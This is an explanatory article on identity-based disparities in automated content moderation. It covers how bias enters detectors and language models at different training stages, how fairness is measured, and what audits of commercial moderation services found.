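# Identity-based disparities in automated content moderation, and whether a model's bias is inherited from its training data

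## How automated moderation works and what it means for a bias to be inherited

Content moderation means monitoring and regulating what people post on online platforms. On the largest platforms, software does most of the initial sorting. For most kinds of violation, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, says it finds more than 90% of the content it acts on before any user reports it (*How technology detects violations*, October 2023).

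An identity-based disparity is a difference in how a moderation system treats speech by, about or against different groups of people. The system may over-flag, marking acceptable speech as a violation, or under-protect, missing real abuse aimed at a group. Researchers have documented both errors many times but agree much less about their cause. A common explanation is that the software inherits its bias from the data it learned from, and many people now explain the biased judgments of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, in the same way. Whether they are right depends on which data they mean and on the stage at which the bias appears.

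### From a written rule to a decision

Moderation begins with a policy, a document that says in ordinary language what users may not post, such as attacks on people because of their religion or sexual orientation. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García et al., 2025), a paper from Spotify, calls the next step operationalisation, in which staff turn the policy into guidelines for annotators (the people who label examples), into training sets and into numerical thresholds. Enforcement then applies all of this to actual posts.

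A detector receives the text of a post, such as "As a gay man I'm sick of this app," sometimes with information about the account, and returns a score. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the task as estimating the probability *p* that a piece of content violates a policy. The platform compares *p* with a threshold *t* and treats the post as a violation if *p* ≥ *t*. If *t* is 0.7, a post that scores 0.72 is treated as a violation and one that scores 0.68 is not, even though the detector rates them almost equally likely to violate the policy. Lowering the threshold catches more abuse but also flags more innocent posts.

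Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that predicts whether a post is, say, hate speech, and a separate system that determines whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to human reviewers. The technology also learns from the reviewers' decisions, so if reviewers habitually make an error, the model can learn to make it too.

People whose posts are deleted can usually appeal. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* confirms that appeals remain available during the company's 2026 move towards AI-first enforcement, and the digital-rights organisation EFF wants human moderators to decide them. Appeals work better against over-flagging than against under-protection, because someone whose post is deleted has a decision to contest, while the target of abuse that the detector missed can only report it and start the process again.

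### Four kinds of detector

The oldest detectors are lists. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026) traces automated moderation back to spam filters, keyword blacklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. A word list is not learned from data. Someone chooses every entry, and the post about the app fails if that person has included "gay". Users get around such lists by changing a letter or two.

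Trained classifiers came next. Annotators label thousands of posts according to the guidelines, and a training program adjusts the classifier's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until that output matches the labels. Early versions represented each word by the words that usually appear near it. Later ones, built on models such as Google's BERT, represented words in the context of the sentence. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that a classifier of this kind "never actually sees the safety policy". The classifier infers a boundary from what the posts labelled unsafe have in common and how they differ from the rest. If most of the training posts that contain "gay" are abusive, the word alone can raise a post's score, regardless of the policy.

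The best-known trained classifier is Perspective API, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw has offered for free since 2017. Other programs send it a short text and get back a toxicity score between 0 and 1. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study it. They warn against reading its score as the chance that a real comment is toxic, because Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset in which half the comments were toxic, a mix that no real forum resembles. Researchers nonetheless turned the scores into yes-or-no labels at thresholds such as 0.7, often without reporting the threshold.

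Jigsaw is closing Perspective. It will keep the service running until December 31, 2026 and offers no direct help with migration, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. It cites evolving AI capabilities and falling demand for a standalone tool of this kind. The closure matters for the study of disparities because much of the published evidence concerns this one system. Hartmann and colleagues have saved its scores for 5.9 million snippets of text, so later researchers can still measure what it did. Explaining those scores will be harder because Jigsaw never documented who the annotators were, and outsiders cannot tell whether a dialect scored badly because of the annotators, their instructions or the posts they saw.

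Guard models are language models tuned to decide whether a text breaks a list of safety rules. For *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) trained the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2, with seven billion parameters, to answer "safe" or "unsafe" when given a numbered list of prohibited categories and a conversation. The probability of the answer's first word serves as the score. Users can rewrite the rules without retraining the model, because the rules are part of the input. But the model is still shaped by what it learned from its tuning set of 13,997 prompts and responses, which a team at Meta labelled. Inan and colleagues designed Llama Guard to screen conversations with chatbots, but vendors and researchers increasingly present guard models as successors to Perspective.

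The newest approach involves no training for moderation. A platform puts its policy into the prompt of a general-purpose language model and has the model judge each post, a method that Palla and colleagues call policy-as-prompt. The model relies on whatever it learned in its general training, and the platform may have labelled no examples except to check the results. The platform can change a rule by editing one sentence, but Palla and colleagues warn that small changes of form, such as bullet points in place of paragraphs or different punctuation, can also alter the output. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) concludes that the method is too unstable to be relied on alone.

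None of these detectors has fully replaced the ones before it. OpenAI first runs small classifiers to find content in a sensitive area, then passes the results to a slower model that reasons from the written policy. It has found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform its policy-based guard model. A disparity on a real platform may therefore arise in one detector and pass through another.

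### How a language model is trained

Guard models and general-purpose models both start with pretraining, the largest stage of training. The model receives stretches of text, mostly from the web, and predicts each next word from the words before it. Training adjusts the weights to make the actual next word more probable, and requires no human labels. From a very large corpus, the model learns grammar, facts and which words tend to appear together, including the words that writers on the internet often use around the names of groups. The result is a base model, which continues a text fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks.

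Instruction tuning teaches a pretrained model to follow instructions. The training objective stays the same, but the model now trains on instructions paired with suitable answers, written by people or generated by other models. This dataset is far smaller than the pretraining corpus. Llama Guard is a narrow case, tuned only on requests for safety assessments paired with verdicts.

In preference tuning, a person or a model compares two or more answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Training then makes answers like the preferred one more likely and answers like the rejected one less likely. Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), train the model directly on these comparisons. If annotators consistently prefer a cautious answer whenever a prompt mentions religion, the model can learn that caution without anyone writing a rule for it.

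Other methods use an intermediate reward model, which gives each answer *A* a single number, *r(A)*. Developers usually fit it so that the probability of a judge preferring *A* to *B* is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of two points means about an 88% chance that the judge prefers *A*. The main model is then trained to produce answers that score well. Developers generally build the reward model from a pretrained language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models differ systematically in their values depending on the base model used. A bias that enters during preference tuning may therefore originate in pretraining, possibly that of a different model.

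### Three kinds of disparity

*Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey by Garg, Masud and colleagues, classifies biases separately by where they enter, such as in the way researchers collect and label posts, and by whom they harm, such as groups defined by race or gender. A system can disadvantage a group in three ways.

An automated moderation system can also treat speech by members of a targeted group worse, such as when they use reclaimed slurs among themselves without hostile meaning. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested nine systems on 300 posts annotated by members of the communities concerned. Llama Guard 3, a later version of Meta's guard model, flagged posts at its highest rates for the slurs aimed at Black people and at gay men, even where the annotators read the use as reclaimed. The annotators were asked to assume that the author belonged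 to the group, which a detector that receives only the text cannot know.

Speech *about* a group can be wrongly scored as toxic, whoever writes it. Hartmann and colleagues recount that in Jigsaw's own early tests, Perspective scored the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic merely because it named an identity. A newspaper's comment about gay men could be scored as toxic for the same reason.

The remaining disparity is in how well moderation protects a group from abuse. OpenAI's moderation model gave many posts in Chance and Chang's dataset a hate score close to zero even though annotators had found the slur derogatory, so abuse of this sort stays up. This was most visible with the b-word, which targets women. Over-flagging and under-protection can come from the same weakness, because a detector that relies on particular words will flag friendly uses of them and miss hostility phrased in other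 words. Measuring these differences is a separate problem, since the comparison depends on which error one counts.

### Inherited, induced and amplified bias

A bias is inherited if it is already present in the base model and persists through later training. It is induced if it is absent or very weak in the base model and a later stage produces it. It is amplified if it is present at one stage and larger after the next. A bias can be both inherited and amplified.

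*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) provides examples of amplified and induced bias from outside moderation. It measures cognitive biases, errors of reasoning familiar from human psychology, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no systematic bias. Instruction tuning amplified the certainty effect, an excessive preference for sure outcomes, in Google's T5 model, raising its score from 0.09 to 0.17. The open model OLMo went from 0.00 to 0.53 on a test of the tendency to accept invalid arguments when their conclusions are believable, which looks like an induced bias.

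A bias that first appears after tuning may not have been caused by it. Itzhak and colleagues distinguish observed bias, which appears in a model's answers, from latent bias, which forms during pretraining and may not show until tuning brings it out. When they swapped tuning datasets between models, models with the same pretrained base had more similar biases than models that shared only tuning data. Comparing scores before and after tuning can therefore show when a bias becomes visible, but not that the tuning data caused it.

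### What "training data" can mean

Someone who says that a model got its bias from its training data may mean the pretraining corpus, the labelled moderation examples or the preference comparisons. Llama Guard is connected to all three. Its base model was trained on Llama 2's pretraining corpus, and Llama Guard was then tuned on examples labelled safe or unsafe. The prompts in those examples come from human preference data about harmlessness made by the AI company Anthropic. Inan and colleagues kept the opening prompts and discarded the original answers. Fixing a bias in one of these sources would leave the others unchanged.

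A bias induced by tuning may therefore still come from data. African American English (AAE) is a variety of English with its own regular grammar that many Black Americans speak. If annotators mark harmless AAE posts as offensive, a model can learn the error from their labels even if its base model showed no sign of it. The bias is then both induced, because it arose after pretraining, and learned from data. The title of *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) obscures this overlap by contrasting the two. The study argues that geopolitical bias in language models arises in post-training, meaning everything after pretraining, and contrasts this with the general assumption that biased pretraining data makes biased models. But the example answers and comparisons used in post-training are also data, produced by people or models.

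One category of system can also affect the training data of another. Hartmann and colleagues report that Google and DeepMind scored pretraining text with Perspective and removed what it flagged. Since Perspective over-flags AAE and writing by and about LGBTQ people, this filtering removes a larger share of such text than of other text. A language model trained on what remains may handle these communities' speech badly, and that bias would count as inherited under the definitions above. It would still come partly from the labels used to train Perspective.

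The competing explanations for a disparity predict different things. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) test the bias transfer hypothesis, which holds that social biases acquired in pretraining carry over into a model's behaviour on a later task. If it is right, the base model should already show the disparity, at least in latent form, and the disparity should survive a change of tuning data. If the labelled examples cause the disparity, whether through the choice of posts or the annotators' judgments, then changing the examples or the annotators should change the result even when the base model stays the same. A disparity that first appears, or grows, after training on comparisons would suggest that preference tuning is the cause. A disparity caused by the policy or the threshold requires no biased training, and should shrink when a platform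 rewrites the rule or moves the cut-off. Some differences may also be due to chance, and may come and go when developers repeat the same training with another random seed.

Recent studies of language models differ on how much social bias changes after early pretraining. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) followed more than 780 checkpoints (copies of models saved during training) and found that social biases emerge very early in pretraining and then stay largely stable, with some types shifting slightly. Gadhia and Hoyle (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, found more change. They asked OLMo 3 to write stories about people with a given occupation and education, and each successive stage of post-training raised the odds, relative to the base model, that the model made the person a woman. The instruction-tuning data contained only 7.7% more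 female than male words, which they considered too small a difference to explain the effect. So a bias that grows during tuning may not reflect a simple word count in the tuning data. These studies concern stereotypes and invented characters, though, and how a model classifies a real post also depends on the rule it is given and the threshold the platform sets.

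## How a disparity is measured

To measure a disparity, researchers run a detector on posts that already have reference labels, usually from annotators, and compare the results for different groups. A violation counts as a true positive (TP) if the detector flags it and a false negative (FN) if it does not. An acceptable post counts as a false positive (FP) if the detector flags it and a true negative (TN) if it does not. Researchers calculate four rates from these counts, separately for each group:

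- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of acceptable posts that the detector flags. It measures over-flagging.
- False negative rate = FN / (FN + TP), the share of violations that the detector misses. It measures under-protection.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged posts that really are violations.
- Flag rate = (TP + FP) / all posts.

Suppose two groups each publish 2,000 posts, with 400 violations in the first group and 100 in the second. In both groups, a detector catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable posts.

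| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 400 | 100 |
| Acceptable posts | 1,600 | 1,900 |
| Violations flagged | 320 | 80 |
| Acceptable posts flagged | 80 | 95 |
| False positive rate | 5% | 5% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| Precision | 80% | 46% |
| Flag rate | 20% | 9% |

Someone who compares error rates will conclude that the detector treats the groups equally. Someone who compares precision may conclude that it is unfair to the second group, because most of the posts it flags there are acceptable, and someone who compares flag rates may conclude that it is harsher on the first.

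Flag rates are the easiest measure to obtain because they require no reference labels. *Watching the AI Watchdogs* (Achara and Chhabra, 2025) used them to compare four commercial moderation services. Its main criterion was demographic parity, under which a fair detector flags the same share of posts for every group. A detector that made no mistakes in the invented example would fail this test, because it would flag 20% of the first group's posts and 5% of the second's. Most of the paper's test comments came from a dataset that Borkan, Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw released with *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019). In the full dataset, annotators rated 28% of the comments mentioning homosexual people as toxic, against 23% of those mentioning heterosexual people, so a detector that matched the annotators' ratings exactly would still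 show a gap of more than five points.

Researchers must also decide whether to compare rates by subtracting or dividing. A rise from 1% to 3% is only two percentage points, but it triples the rate. For this reason, *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, 2025) divides each group's false positive rate by the rate for the whole dataset.

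### Why equal error rates and equal precision conflict

The second group in the example has 1,900 acceptable posts and only 100 violations. The detector wrongly flags 5% of the acceptable posts, which makes 95 false positives, more than the 80 violations it catches.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general relationship. The paper concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had called COMPAS biased because its false positive rate was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white ones. Its developer replied that its precision was the same for both. The two claims are compatible. If *p* is the share of cases that are truly positive (in moderation, the violation rate), then:

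False positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − false negative rate)

If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate but different values of *p*, their false positive rates must differ.

In the moderation example, a platform might want 80% precision for both groups while catching 80% of each group's violations. The detector would then wrongly flag 20 of the second group's 1,900 acceptable posts, a rate of about 1%. It would be nearly five times as likely to flag an acceptable post from the first group. If the platform also required a false positive rate of about 1% for the first group, the detector would have to miss about 83% of that group's violations. Chouldechova suggests that letting precision differ between groups may sometimes be better. A developer can do this by setting a separate threshold for each group.

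Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores. They set three conditions. The score must be calibrated within each group, so that about 70% of each group's posts with a score of 0.7 are violations. Acceptable posts must have the same average score in both groups, and so must violations. No scoring method, human or automated, can meet all three unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal violation rates. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal rates.

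Violation rates differ between groups in moderation data. Annotators rated 8% of comments in Borkan and colleagues' dataset as toxic, but 14% of those mentioning women and 21% of those mentioning transgender people. A gap in precision or error rates may therefore reflect how much abuse a group attracts, and does not by itself show that the detector learned a bias from its training data. This explanation is harder to apply when a detector has higher rates of both false positives and false negatives for one group. Moving a threshold lowers one error rate and raises the other, so such a detector is worse at telling that group's violations from its acceptable posts.

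### Comparing scores instead of decisions

Error rates depend on the threshold. Achara and Chhabra used 0.5, and when they tried 0.7 they found that the choice could make a service look either fairer or less fair. Borkan and colleagues avoid choosing a threshold by asking whether the detector ranks posts in the right order. Their metrics build on the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen acceptable post gets a lower score than a randomly chosen violation. An AUC of 1 means that the detector always ranks such pairs correctly, and 0.5 is no better than chance. For each identity group they calculate three versions:

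- Subgroup AUC compares acceptable and toxic comments that both mention the group. A low value means that the detector cannot tell them apart.
- BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) compares acceptable comments that mention the group with toxic comments that do not. A low value points to over-flagging.
- BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) compares toxic comments that mention the group with acceptable comments that do not. A low value points to missed abuse.

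Suppose a detector scores all acceptable comments about a group 0.6 and all toxic ones 0.9, but scores comments about other subjects 0.1 if acceptable and 0.5 if toxic. Subgroup AUC is a perfect 1 because the detector ranks the comments about the group correctly. BPSN AUC is 0 because any threshold low enough to catch the toxic comments about other subjects will also flag every acceptable comment about the group.

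An early version of Perspective came close to this pattern. On simple test sentences containing the word "homosexual", its subgroup AUC was 0.98 but its BPSN AUC was only 0.43, so more often than not it ranked an acceptable sentence with that word above a toxic sentence without it. A later version, which Jigsaw trained to reduce the bias, had a BPSN AUC of 0.91. Values were lower on real comments and varied more between groups.

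Different violation rates do not distort these metrics, because each one draws its acceptable comments from a single pool and its toxic comments from another. But the metrics can miss a smaller shift in scores. If acceptable comments score 0.3 when they mention a group and 0.1 when they do not, and all toxic comments score above 0.6, every AUC is perfect. Yet among acceptable comments, a platform with a threshold of 0.25 would flag only those that mention the group. Borkan and colleagues therefore add the average equality gap, which compares the scores of acceptable comments that mention the group with those of acceptable comments that do not, and does the same for toxic comments. It runs from −0.5 to 0.5, with 0 meaning no overall shift. In one of their simulations it reached 0.42 while BPSN AUC was 0.99.

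### Matched pairs

Posts about different groups also differ in subject, tone and vocabulary, and any of these can affect a detector's errors. A matched pair controls for them by using two sentences that differ only in the identity term. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018), Garg, Perot and colleagues report a model that gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance. They measure the average absolute difference between a sentence's score, *f(x)*, and its score with another identity term, *f(x′)*. A detector passes if |*f(x)* − *f(x′)*| stays within a chosen limit for every pair.

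Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, show how much this control can change a result. They tested four language models on HateCheck, a published set of short statements for testing hate speech detectors. It includes 421 sentence templates worded identically for seven groups. For each template, they took a model's error on one group and subtracted its average error on the other six. Without this control, GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of the non-hateful statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. On identical templates, the excess fell to 3.6 percentage points. Most of the errors came from reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. Gaps in missed hateful statements remained on identical templates. Hy4 missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other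 groups, and DeepSeek Flash did so 4.4 points more often.

A matched-pair test assumes that both sentences should get the same score. Garg, Perot and colleagues point out that "That's so gay" is a common insult and "That's so straight" is not, so a good detector should score them differently. Such cases are more likely among toxic comments, so the researchers concentrate on pairs made from non-toxic ones.

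Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection*, give the example of a post telling Mexicans to go back to their countries, which stops being hate speech if "women" replaces "Mexicans". To exclude such swaps, they keep only those that the language model GPT-2 rates as at least as probable as the original sentence. When they checked the method by choosing between two possible swaps themselves, their choice matched the model's 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The filter worked less well in Dutch. Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, found that it accepted ungrammatical sentences and a swap that changed "coming out as female" to "coming out as young".

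The same objection applies to part of Wang and Song's result. Hy4 did not flag "I really can't stand women like you", and its output described the sentence as personal dislike of an individual, but it did flag the version about trans people. "Woman" is a more ordinary word for an individual than "trans person" is, so the two sentences may not be equally hostile to a group. That difference cannot explain why Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening", which attacks the whole group.

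Pairs can also miss disparities. A detector might treat "Muslim" and "Christian" alike but give a higher score to any post containing "mosque". Swapping "Muslim" for "Christian" leaves "mosque" in both versions, so the test finds no disparity, even though Muslims who write about their mosque face more false positives. Tests may also favour simple sentences. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) compared several ways of writing the second sentence of a pair for testing Perspective. Deleting the identity term often left broken English, and the sentences where deletion worked were mostly easy ones, on which plain substitution succeeded 98.5% of the time.

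Dialect is even harder to test by swapping words, because no single word marks it. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes research by Hofmann and colleagues in which language models expressed relatively positive stereotypes about African Americans when a prompt named their race, but made negative judgments when only the dialect implied it. A test that swapped the names of races would have missed those judgments.

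### Deciding which posts belong to a group

Studies often have data on what a post is about but not on who wrote it. The annotators of Borkan and colleagues' dataset recorded which identities each comment referred to, but not the identity of its author. Achara and Chhabra describe the danger as unfair treatment of content "belonging to users from minority groups", yet they tested for it largely on these comments. A high false positive rate on comments mentioning gay people harms discussion of gay people, but does not show how often the detector flags posts by gay users. To measure the effect of a speaker's identity, a test has to vary that identity. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) did this by keeping each joke the same and changing who told it to whom. Models refused jokes up to 67.5% more often when the speaker belonged to a privileged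 group.

Researchers comparing Black and white authors rarely know each author's race, so many infer it from dialect. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) used a common tool for this, a model that Blodgett and colleagues trained on 60 million tweets. It estimates the probability that each tweet is in African American English (AAE), white-aligned English, Hispanic English or another variety. The model learned these categories by matching the locations of tweets with US census data, so its training data included no confirmed examples of any author's race or dialect.

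In their survey of bias in toxic speech detection, Garg and colleagues warn that a model used to identify tweets by Black authors may treat particular slurs and swear words as signs of a Black author. Those words also raise toxicity scores, so if the model sorts tweets by them, the "Black" sample will score as more toxic partly because of how the researchers selected it. In one dataset the survey describes, which took authors' race from their Twitter profiles, some of these words were more strongly associated with white authors. Also, not all Black people write in African American English, and people of other races sometimes imitate it.

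Some studies keep only the tweets that the dialect model classifies with high confidence. *How AI Fails* (2025) required a probability above 80%. This removes doubtful cases, but it probably also favours tweets with the most obvious dialect features, and a confident model can still be wrong about the author. Self-reported race is better evidence. Garg and colleagues cite a collection of 5.4 million tweets from 4,132 survey participants, on which toxicity models also flagged Black authors' tweets more often. The disparity is therefore not simply a product of inferring race from dialect, although a higher flag rate does not show how many flags were mistakes. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, Nery and colleagues, 2024) added two sets of spoken interviews to social media data and still found bias against AAE expressions in most of the methods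 tested.

Only 374 of those 4,132 participants were Black, and rates are less certain for small groups. Borkan and colleagues had annotators label 450,000 comments for identity, but only 1,291 mentioned heterosexual people, and about 294 of those were toxic. If a detector missed 20% of the 294, the 95% margin of error on its false negative rate would be nearly five points either way. With 25 toxic comments, the margin would be about 16 points. Margins this wide can hide a real disparity or make a chance difference look like one.

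### Biased reference labels

All the error rates and AUC metrics above treat the reference labels as correct. Suppose two groups each write 1,000 harmless posts, and annotators wrongly mark 20% of the first group's and 5% of the second's as violations. A model that copies the annotators perfectly will flag 200 harmless posts from the first group and 50 from the second. It will have no false positives or false negatives in either group when measured against the annotators' labels.

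A more accurate model can look worse when the labels used to test it contain errors. If each group contains another 100 real violations, all labelled correctly, a model that makes no mistakes will flag only those. Because of the annotators' errors, the labels record 300 violations in the first group and 150 in the second, so the model appears to miss 67% of the first group's violations and 33% of the second's. A researcher would conclude that the model under-protects people from abuse in the first group, even though it flagged every real violation.

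The labels also make the violation rates look unequal, at 27% and 14%, although the true rate is 9% in both groups. The researcher might then attribute a gap in precision or error rates to the arithmetic that Chouldechova describes, when the labelling caused it. Chouldechova gives a similar warning about crime data, which include only the offenders whom the police identify. If the police are more likely to catch offenders from one group, a test of the prediction tool may be misleading.

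Borkan and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics assume reliable labels. This is a practical concern in moderation because annotators' racial beliefs affect which posts they call toxic, as *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts. Borkan and colleagues collected many ratings for each comment, which reduces random disagreement but does not correct an error that most annotators share. They also used template sentences that are clearly toxic or clearly harmless whichever group they name. Matched pairs also help because the researcher only has to know that both sentences deserve the same label, not which one.

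The labels on even carefully written test sentences depend on how the test defines hate speech. In Wang and Song's study, all four models classified 26 statements differently from HateCheck, and 24 of these were abuse of individuals or attacks on targets that are not protected groups. One was "You are human garbage", which HateCheck labels non-hateful because it does not attack anyone for belonging to a protected group. Flagging it would be correct on a platform whose rules also forbid personal abuse.

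## What audits of moderation systems have found

Vendors of moderation software rarely let outsiders inspect its training data or internal workings, but researchers can audit a service by sending it texts and recording its answers. An audit shows which groups a system treats differently, and any theory of the cause has to explain those differences. Most of the evidence comes from three large audits published in 2025, which mainly covered systems from 2024. Most of the vendors have since released newer systems.

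### Acceptable text about nine groups

Proebsting and colleagues measured how often five services block acceptable text about nine groups of people. The services were Perspective, Google Cloud's moderation service, the moderation endpoint that OpenAI offers to developers, Llama Guard, and Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude with a short moderation prompt that Anthropic publishes. The groups include men and white, straight and Christian people, so the results can show whether majority groups fare better.

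The speech suppression measure is a group's false positive rate divided by the rate for the whole dataset, so a value of 2 means a service wrongly flags acceptable text about the group twice as often as acceptable text in general. For Google and Perspective, which return scores, the ratio uses median scores on acceptable text instead of false positive rates.

Four of the seven datasets contain short texts, 543,859 in all. They are online comments, tweets, posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront and template sentences. The results for these texts were:

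| Texts about | Google | Perspective | OpenAI | Llama Guard | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.65 | 1.41 | 1.47 |
| Men | 0.83 | 0.98 | 1.59 | 1.33 | 1.35 |
| Non-Christian religions | 1.20 | 1.28 | 2.19 | 2.05 | 1.80 |
| Christians | 1.18 | 0.71 | 1.23 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| LGBT people | 0.70 | 1.58 | 1.35 | 1.42 | 0.92 |
| Straight people | 0.67 | 1.24 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 0.65 |
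| Non-white people | 0.58 | 0.95 | 1.35 | 2.27 | 1.25 |
| White people | 0.70 | 1.55 | 2.04 | 2.33 | 1.97 |
| Disability | 1.00 | 1.16 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.92 |

OpenAI's moderation endpoint wrongly flagged about 44% of acceptable texts about non-Christian religions, compared with about 20% of acceptable texts overall.

For gender, religion and sexual orientation, every service treated text about the marginalised group worse, though sometimes only slightly. For race, all five services instead treated acceptable text about white people worse than acceptable text about non-white people, although Llama Guard's two values were almost equal. In the largest dataset, which Borkan and colleagues released, Claude blocked 12,407 of the 19,574 acceptable comments about white people, or 63%.

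The high values for white people could partly reflect heated arguments about race in the comments. Proebsting and colleagues read a sample of 50 errors from each service. Of OpenAI's 50 errors on the short texts, 42 concerned politics and 23 contained biased speech against a named group. Annotators had rated those comments acceptable, but a stricter platform might well remove some of them.

The other three datasets contain 23,722 longer texts, mostly summaries of films and television episodes. The gap between men and women also reversed in these texts. OpenAI's endpoint had a value of 5.05 for men and 2.95 for women, while Claude's values were 2.96 for men and 1.46 for women. Claude blocked about a quarter of the acceptable texts about men.

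This result probably owes more to the films' content than to their being about men. To find films about men, the researchers used sources such as Wikipedia's lists of films about brothers, kings and princes. For women, they used a list of films that pass the Bechdel test, which requires two named female characters to talk about something other than a man. They counted a summary as acceptable if the film or episode was rated PG-13 or lower, or the television equivalent. Violence was the most common theme among the wrongly flagged texts for most services, and films about kings may contain more of it. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot attribute the errors in this part of the data to identity alone because the content also differs.

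Regressions that accounted for all nine groups, text length and type of dataset separate some of these influences. Text about a non-Christian religion had about 3.1 times the odds of being wrongly flagged by OpenAI, 3.8 times by Claude and 5.4 times by Llama Guard, and it also received higher scores from Google and Perspective. This was the only group that did worse with all five services.

Yet this disparity largely disappears on the template sentences, which put different identity terms into the same phrases. The values for non-Christian religions on these sentences were 0.10 for OpenAI, 0.57 for Perspective, 0.71 for Llama Guard and 0.85 for Claude, all better than average. Words like "Muslim" are therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect on real comments. The surrounding argument, or the labels annotators gave it, must contribute. However, the templates are an easy test for OpenAI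 because it trained its endpoint on similar sentences.

Only Google had a high value for non-Christian religions on the templates, at 2.16, and its value for Christians was the same. Google's service scores texts for topics such as "Religion & Belief", "Health" and "Politics" as well as for toxicity, and Proebsting and colleagues used the highest score in any category. A harmless sentence about a church can therefore score highly just because it concerns religion. A platform that blocked every text with a high score in any category would suppress religious speech, but one that used only the toxicity score might not.

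### Over-flagging and missed abuse together

A service can avoid false positives by flagging very little, so testing it only on acceptable text doesn't show how much hateful text it misses. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of error in five commercial services (OpenAI, Perspective, Google, Microsoft and Amazon). They sent about five million queries between March and August 2024 and compared results for eight marginalised groups. They balanced acceptable and hateful texts within each group, so differences in the share of hateful text cannot explain the gaps between groups.

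Two of their four datasets illustrate the main result. Civil Comments, from Borkan and colleagues, contains mostly explicit abuse in fairly long comments. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) contains many posts that imply a stereotype without stating it.

| Service | False positives, Civil Comments | Missed abuse, Civil Comments | False positives, SBIC | Missed abuse, SBIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
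| Amazon | 8% | 8% | 13% | 25% |
| Google | 58% | 2% | 50% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 20% | 28% | 32% | 42% |
| OpenAI | 17% | 26% | 9% | 53% |
| Perspective | 3% | 21% | 22% | 55% |

Every service missed more abuse when it was implicit. Google missed the least abuse in both datasets, but only by flagging at least half of the acceptable texts. On ToxiGen, a largely machine-written dataset of implicit hate, Google flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, although 200 of the 400 were acceptable. Perspective wrongly flagged only about 1% of acceptable statements there, but missed 75% of hateful ones.

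Under-protection also varied by group. In the implicit datasets, most services often missed hate speech against disabled people. Microsoft's service was especially prone to missing abuse of Asian and Latino people. Hartmann and colleagues suspect that training datasets contain too few examples of abuse aimed at these groups, but they could not check because no vendor gave them access to its training data.

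Which groups a system handled best or worst depended heavily on the dataset. On Civil Comments, OpenAI's endpoint was less accurate at separating hateful from acceptable comments about LGBTQ people than about any other group, with an AUC of 0.72. On HateXplain, a dataset of short posts, it was most accurate for LGBTQ people, with an AUC of 0.95. An auditor who used only one of these datasets could have mistaken the result for a general property of the endpoint. Perspective's overall AUC was 0.97 on Civil Comments, which Jigsaw published, but between 0.70 and 0.83 on the other datasets.

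In a second experiment, the researchers swapped terms within 34 matched pairs, such as "gay" and "straight". Every service gave terms for LGBTQ people higher hate scores than their counterparts, both in templates and in real posts. The effect was much larger for "gay" than for most other LGBTQ terms. The largest gaps overall were in Amazon's scores for terms for Muslims and Jewish people. Terms for Latino people usually scored lower than the baseline terms for white people.

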